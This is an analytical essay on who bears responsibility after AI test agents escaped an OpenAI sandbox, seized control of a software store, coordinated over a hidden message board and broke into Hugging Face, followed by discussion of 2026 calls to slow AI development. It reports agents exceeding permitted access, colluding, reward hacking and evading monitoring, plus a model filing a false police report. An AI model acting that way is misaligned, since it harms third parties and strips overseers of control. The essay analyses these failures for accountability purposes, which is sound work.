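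### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, where they found agents exchanging messages through the software store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

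On 5 July, after the store failed under the load, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, and the company rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

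The table lists the main human decisions behind the incident and whom OpenAI's report identifies as having made them.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To use a test with possibly impossible tasks and let agents work on them at length | Not stated |
| To give isolated agents a shared software store and shared login details | Not stated |
| To monitor agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, not in research tests | Not stated |
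| How many responders to have on call, and how to train them | Not discussed |
| To let the test continue on 27 June | On-call response staff advised it |
| To resume testing on 7 July | Not stated |
| How soon the test results were needed | Not discussed |

OpenAI also says the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" were unaware of the message board in early July. Responders had found it more than a week earlier, so either they did not tell the leaders or the leaders did not take it in. The decision about monitoring mattered too. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

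METR's investigation could not fill these gaps. OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' actions in far more detail than anyone has described the staff's.

### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

There is little public evidence that competition shaped any of these decisions. OpenAI gives no competitive reason for resuming the tests within two days of discovering that agents had taken over the store. California blames a company culture of growth and "rapid model development". One would expect such a culture in a race, but it can have other causes. Nobody seems to have identified a rival's launch that OpenAI was trying to beat, as reporters did with GPT-4o.

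Staff may still have felt unwritten pressure, since responders who know their company is in a hurry do not need to be told to keep a test running. But anyone who claims they had no choice has to show what the consequences of stopping would have been, and OpenAI's later conduct suggests that those consequences were bearable. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack, so it could probably have kept one test switched off for another week in early July.

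### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. Unlike Florida's Attorney General, Bonta did not name Sam Altman.

Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", and that the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He has so far sued only organisations, but he may have little choice while OpenAI holds the records that would show who made which decisions. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen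 redacted messages.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. That claim is stronger for the later part of the summer. In early May, before any agent had escaped, an engineer might reasonably have thought the sandbox would hold. By 7 July the company had found both unauthorised internet access and a takeover of the store. On Thompson's account, OpenAI need not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. If proved, this would count heavily against the company.

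The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to California, OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to its own agents, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

The state is seeking money and court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state is also asking for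 any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

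Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or try to restrain the models through prompts. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a single case. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

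But a company is still responsible for how it handled its own warnings, even if its rivals had the same problem, as the owner of the tugs without radios found. The nonprofits' suit also suggests that naming each company and examining what it did is a better response to an industry-wide failure than excusing everyone.

### Bugs and scapegoats

The problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in her 1996 article on computer software. The others are the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for what it does. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, managers, hospital staff and the manufacturer all contributed to the overdoses, and because the program was faulty,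 it was easy to blame a glitch.

Cooper and colleagues argued in 2022 that machine learning strengthens the excuse about bugs, because developers expect a statistical model to make some errors. OpenAI's report contains two versions of this excuse. The company stresses that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software store. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models.

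Both statements may be correct, but they support a different conclusion. Someone who knows that software contains undiscovered flaws and that models cheat should not build a sandbox that one more flaw can open. OpenAI now accepts this and says that no one should ever assume any single control is fully robust. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing forbidden systems, and that both had increased during training runs that led to the model. This was a fault in how OpenAI trained the model, and people could have looked for it earlier.

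### Could the company be to blame if nobody in it is?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible for something even when its members are blameless or only slightly to blame. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and can control which one it takes. A company with regular procedures for making decisions can meet all three conditions.

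The argument rests on a puzzle about voting. In an invented example, three managers must vote on whether to restart a test. They agree to restart it only if the rebuilt store is secure *and* staff would quickly notice an escape.

| | Is the store secure? | Would staff notice? | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Manager B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager C** | No | Yes | No |
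| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each question separately and the company follows the results, it restarts the test, although two of the three managers think it should not. Each manager may have judged the evidence sensibly. List and Pettit would say that the company still made a bad decision through its own procedure, and that blaming only individuals would leave out some of the blame that is due.

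One of their examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But a manslaughter prosecution of the company failed, because English law then allowed a company to be convicted only if one senior person was individually guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007.

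American courts have sometimes dealt with similar gaps in a company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, since a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among departments. By that reasoning, OpenAI knew about the message board on 27 June, even if its leaders did not. Later courts have often read the decision narrowly.

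Braham and van Hees doubt that outcomes with no responsible individual are common. They think responsibility is more often fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of what happened and perhaps nobody responsible for all of it. Even in the voting example, somebody chose the procedure, and Manager B could have pointed out that it was about to produce a result most of the voters opposed.

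Fragmentation fits the Hugging Face case better. One person or team answers for the shared login, another for the thin monitoring, and another for the restart. The blanks in the table of decisions show only that outsiders do not know who these people are. Someone at OpenAI presumably knows who approved the restart, so it would be premature to call this a responsibility gap. Nobody who kept quiet about a message board in June can be blamed for the whole chain of events that followed, but List and Pettit are still right that the company should answer for how its parts worked together.

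### Whether the agents are hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described another kind of "responsibility gap". A person can be blamed for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and the makers of a machine that learns cannot predict how it will behave after it has learned. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

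Matthias's argument requires more than unpredictable details. If a man's dog has bitten two visitors, he is to blame for leaving the gate open even though he cannot predict whom it will bite next. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that one agent would organise hundreds of others to study a scoring check that did not exist, but OpenAI had been warned, and it could isolate the agents, watch them and switch them off. Matthias's responsibility gap is more plausible for the first attempt to escape, on 8 May, when an agent faced a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without the internet.

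The agents themselves might also seem to be wrongdoers. Of the 533 agents established on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least one agent declined, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* asked for its name so that people could honour it.

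Today's agents probably cannot deserve praise or blame, but even if they could, Zimmerman's argument about the two gunmen implies that OpenAI would be no less to blame. If 700 human contractors had broken into Hugging Face from OpenAI's offices after weeks of warnings, people would still ask who had been supervising them.

### The person nearest the alarm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the human operator of a complex automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them, because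 it showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

The pattern appeared again after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised the safety culture at Uber, which had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

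At OpenAI, the on-call staff of 27 June are the most likely crumple zone. Their decision is the only one in the table that OpenAI attributes to anyone, and it looks terrible in hindsight. OpenAI does not criticise them, but a reader looking for the person who could have stopped the attack will find them first. They had not chosen the shared store or decided how closely to monitor research tests, and nothing in the report suggests that they had a rule for when to stop one.

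OpenAI has since supplied such a rule. It expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. A responder no longer has to justify an interruption alone in the middle of the night. The earlier responders had no such rule, but they may still deserve some blame because they had found agents misusing the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Under Thompson's reasonable bureaucrat standard, the amount of blame depends on what an average responder with their training and authority would have done.

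### Giving each job a name

Thompson's complaint that the 9/11 Commission did not say who had failed applies closely to OpenAI's report. OpenAI writes that the message board was "not apparent to leaders" and that "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", without saying who restarted them. A company facing lawsuits has good reasons not to publish an engineer's name, but OpenAI could have identified the office that approved the restart.

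Thompson's design responsibility could prevent this. Whoever holds it is accountable for neglecting faults in the organisation's structure, even if somebody else makes the final mistake. A person with design responsibility for containment at OpenAI would have had to ask in May why agents were reaching the internet, and who would be told if they did it again.

OpenAI's plans partly address the problem of many hands. The company promises to clarify who has the right to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. But it also speaks of identifying which *teams* must take part in a response, and a team can have the same problem as a company.

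British banks have worked under a stricter rule, the Senior Managers Regime, since March 2016. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Banks must now give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise her if they show that she did not take reasonable steps for someone in her position. The government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps.

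TSB shows how this works with a technical failure. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed, and many people could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready, although he had not caused the whole failure. This is close to what Thompson recommends, since the organisation pays and a particular person answers for a particular omission.

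No law appears to do the same for AI developers yet, though a few come near it.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, including how the company makes sure staff follow it | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Designate senior staff responsible for compliance | The company |
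| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Assign the oversight and management of severe risks to suitable people at each level, including executives | The company |

The European code comes closest, because it separates the people who manage a risk from those who check on them. But signing it is voluntary, and it does not let a regulator fine an executive who neglects the risk assigned to her. New York's governor and legislature later agreed on changes that brought the RAISE Act nearer to California's law.

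Such a rule would also make competition harder to use as an excuse. A manager who is personally accountable for containment has a reason to resist when a colleague says that a rival is about to launch, and she can cite her legal duty rather than her own worries. This works only if she has the power to stop a test. Otherwise, a company could appoint a compliance officer with an impressive title but no authority, who would take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent.

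### Will people hide their mistakes?

The usual objection to naming individuals is that frightened people stop reporting errors, and there is good evidence for it. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, the management scholar Amy Edmondson found that some of the best-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safe to admit them. American aviation relies on the same idea. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

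AI developers have similar fears about outside scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls when drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. If investigators soften their wording to keep a company's cooperation, they will find it especially hard to write that a named vice-president ignored a warning.

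The objection is much stronger against punishing the on-call staff than against naming senior managers in advance. A responder who expects to lose her job for a wrong call will record fewer doubts. A manager whose duty is to make sure doubts reach her has a reason to encourage staff to record them, provided that regulators penalise her for failing to listen and not for every bad outcome. Regulators have also used the British regime against a threat to open reporting, fining Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

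It is less clear how well the regime works overall. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed it in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Regulators have fined few managers. Critics also complain that the regime encourages managers to collect evidence that they took reasonable steps instead of thinking about the risk.

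Different bodies can also handle fact-finding and punishment. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes to find their causes, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Another critic of OpenAI's terms, commenting on the same METR report, wanted AI companies to allow investigators that kind of access and editorial independence, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. An investigator with such powers could have asked who restarted the test on 7 July without needing OpenAI to agree that the question was in scope.

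## The 2026 calls to slow down and the reply that companies can simply stop

A week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, news emerged that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help find ways to slow AI development. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had also said they supported slowing down. Officials and advisers in Washington replied that any company worried about its technology could simply stop. If they are right, companies cannot excuse either a particular launch date or their part in the race as a whole by saying they had no choice.

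### A letter, a resignation and an essay

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI staff warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Stan (2026) reported the statement on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,386.

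Some of the signatories apply that pressure themselves. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A junior engineer who signs a statement that competition makes it hard for her employer to slow down is describing something she can't control, whereas Amodei is partly describing the pressure Anthropic puts on OpenAI.

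On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon did what William Saunders recommends to employees who see bad decisions go uncorrected. Saunders's former colleagues had no such public support from a senior member of staff in 2024.

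Three days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. That weekend, Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet.

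Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

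Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He will therefore find it difficult to use business pressure as an excuse if OpenAI moves too fast.

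### Three replies

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI as a contest with China, and his allies consider the executives' fears overblown or self-serving.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks did not object to their slowing down but opposed what he thought they wanted in return. He accused them of seeking a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and a system of government approval that would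 replace product liability. He thought liability and the market already discipline them enough.

A week later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told Fox News that a company that really believes its technology is unsafe can just stop without anyone forcing it to. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, accepted that Amodei is sincere but thought his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry without letting the industry write the rules. He also doubted that evaluators inside a company would stay independent, because they would depend on Anthropic's backers if those backers paid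 them well, and would end up applying for the better-paid jobs around them if they earned only a fifth as much.

All three men think the decision about how fast to go belongs to the companies. Kratsios concludes that the government doesn't need to act, and Sacks concludes that courts should deal with any harm afterwards. Karpf concludes that the decision is too important to leave to the companies. So agreeing that a company could stop settles who is to blame if it doesn't, but not whether the government should make it stop.

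Kratsios's advice is also hard to reconcile with an earlier statement by another member of the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the day Coxon resigned, Bessent told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If every American developer took Kratsios's advice, the United States would pause, though Kratsios presumably did not expect them to take it.

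His advice is sound for a company whose own product is the danger. A drug company that suspects its pill of killing patients should withdraw it, whatever its competitors sell. But Amodei is also worried about models that other companies build, and Anthropic can't remove that danger by closing. Sacks also relies on liability, but a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, and it could not compensate anyone for the largest disasters these executives describe.

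Amodei answered Sacks's point about liability in his second essay, on 30 November. He wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This removes half of Sacks's objection, but the other half, about a cartel, is more serious.

### When an offer to slow down is sincere

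The executives had in effect said that they would slow down if the others did. Whether to believe them depends on what each would do if the others agreed. In the earlier table of two developers, a company got 4 by rushing while its rival took care. Suppose that payoff were 2.5 instead and the others stayed the same.

| | B takes care | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 2.5 |
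| **A goes for speed** | A: 2.5, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B takes care, A now does better by taking care too, getting 3 instead of 2.5, but if B rushes, A still does better by rushing. Each company now does best by matching the other, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. The change in payoffs makes sense if rushing ahead alone might cause a disaster that ruins the winner too, because winning is then worth less.

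In the prisoner's dilemma, A would rush even if B slowed down, but A would still like B to slow down because that raises A's result from 2 to 4. A therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends to do, so B learns nothing from the promise. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk. In the assurance game, the same promise is sincere because A does better by slowing down if B does too.

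Even a sincere promise may fail to convince a rival. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in a game like this may want the other to cooperate even after deciding not to cooperate himself. In the table, a company that has decided to rush gets 2.5 if its rival takes care and 2 if its rival rushes too. It would therefore make the same promise as a company that meant to keep it, so B needs better evidence than A's promise.

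The numbers indicate how much better. Treat them as amounts rather than rankings, and let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will take care. Taking care is the better choice for A if

3p + (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/3. An evaluator inside B who raised A's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would change A's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust would, because rushing is better by 1 whatever p is.

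The executives' warnings suggest that they are in an assurance game. Someone who agrees with Hubinger about the danger can hardly value winning a reckless race at 4, unless he is confident that his own company would escape the disaster. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a similar argument about governments in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025). A state races to build superintelligence because it thinks the winner will have decisive power over everyone else. But if the winner would have that much power, the race could provoke a war or end with an AI that nobody controls. They concluded that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game.

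This conclusion requires both sides to believe in the danger. If B thinks the fears are overblown, B still gets its payoff of 4 by rushing, so it will rush whatever A does, and A has to expect that. One unconvinced competitor is enough to spoil an agreement that the others sincerely want. A company that says "we can't slow down" in these circumstances mostly means that it doesn't trust a rival, and it should be able to say which rival and what would change its mind.

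### A race that rewards the careless

Real races have more than two competitors, and each can take more or less care. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

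A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it sees a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win with safety level s, it can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also what it can expect to get. It will hold back only if

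s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. That is the most safety the leader can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent, although nobody has become any better at building safe AI.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and shrinks when skill matters more than cutting corners. They were surprised that information also tends to increase the danger. The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

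| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks, while one that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety. But at the lower level of enmity, two teams that each know both teams' strength are safer than two that each know only their own, because a team with a clear lead can be careful and still win.

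In this model, the advice to "just stop" works well in some cases and badly in others. When the teams know nothing, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, or 1 if that is lower. With five teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team drops out, the chance falls to 50 per cent, so stopping alone can reduce the risk even when the other teams carry on racing.

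When the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on who stops. With the enmity still at 0.5, consider a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team, which is only 0.05 ahead of the third. The leader has room to be fairly careful, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader stops, the remaining two teams are only 0.05 apart and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the two gaps are swapped, the leader's exit lowers the chance from 90 to 40 per cent. Amodei says that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and when the whole field is that close, one exit may change little.

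The model leaves out much that matters, including any chance for the teams to reach an agreement. It also assumes that all the teams are equally careful by temperament, which Amodei would dispute. But it helps show which factors executives can influence. They have a good deal of control over enmity and information, but little over how much skill matters or how many other people start AI companies.

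Enmity depends on how bad each company thinks it would be for another to win. Companies founded by people who distrusted an existing developer start with a lot of it, and lawsuits such as the one Musk brought against OpenAI and Altman in 2024 do not reduce it. Some enmity may be justified. If a dictatorship would use superintelligence to rule the world, Amodei has good reason to fear its victory. But the more a company fears a rival's success, the more safety it will give up to win, so an executive who exaggerates how bad that success would be makes the race more dangerous.

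The companies also control what their rivals know. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. Two days later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more powerful than anything it sold, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Every competitor could conclude that it was further behind than it had thought. Secrecy about capabilities is also dangerous, because the public has a right to some warning of what is coming. But in an assurance game, companies need to know how carefully the others are working, and outside evaluators can tell them that without revealing who is ahead.

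### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic's decision of 30 November to delay its next training run is good evidence of what one company can do alone. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and related work.

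Amodei called the delay substantial, because American companies are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's modelling suggested it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its other research.

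Anthropic's other new restriction may have more effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

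| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
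| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so they are not independent. A repeated wait has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, so the real delay is shorter. Häggström thought the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thought slowing only to 85 would have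 been a fairer comparison.

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the claim that companies cannot delay. A company that refuses a delay of that length in future will have to explain why Anthropic could manage one.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much extra time one delay gives everyone. It doesn't establish the other claim, "it would not help", because Anthropic also aimed to use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. If a hundred more people working on safety find a serious fault in January, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Lifland also saw some value in practising the 14-day wait, since a company that has tried a restriction once will find it easier to extend.

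The low estimate also counts against the argument that a slightly longer delay would let a competitor take the lead. If a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, the developer can't have lost much of the lead that matters for safety. The commercial loss could be larger, because a product that arrives six weeks late loses six weeks of sales. That would be a reason to design restrictions better, for example by limiting the research itself, as Lifland recommends.

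Neither figure shows what would happen if Anthropic held back for a year. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had said would greatly reduce the risk. On their figures, if the effect grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every model. The effect seems to grow more slowly, so the wait would probably have to be even longer. Amodei's worries about competitors become much more reasonable when the waits are that long.

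### What the rivals did

OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In the proposal, OpenAI wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and described commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. A company that was racing only because it had to would have little need to argue for competition. By 5 December, apparently no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though five days is a short time to decide on one.

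The earlier pause, in August, is a useful comparison because more time has passed. When OpenAI stopped some of its work over the risks of its coming model, Astra, Anthropic did not follow. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause did not hurt OpenAI much. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by mid-month Fortune was describing the company as at the front of the race.

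Restraint may even have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. A reputation for recklessness harms a company that depends so heavily on a few hundred talented people, and simple payoff tables leave out that harm.

Each of the two leading companies paused once without the other, and neither lost its place. The pauses lasted weeks and came at times the companies chose, and each company may have been able to pause because the other had problems of its own. Still, these episodes are better evidence than a forecast, and they suggest that a company that takes care alone is more likely to face a temporary setback than to fail.

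### Would an agreement be a cartel?

Sacks's complaint about antitrust has some historical basis. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new products restricts supply, as cartels do. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, which in effect set a common pace for that technology.

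Good intentions are not a reliable antitrust defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that people who think competition itself is dangerous should take the matter to Congress. Five AI companies that privately agreed not to train larger models for a year would risk the same ruling.

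Amodei is therefore right that his second step is legally difficult. But the law concerns agreements, and a company that decides alone to delay its model has not made one. Neither OpenAI in August nor Anthropic in November needed a waiver. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1961.

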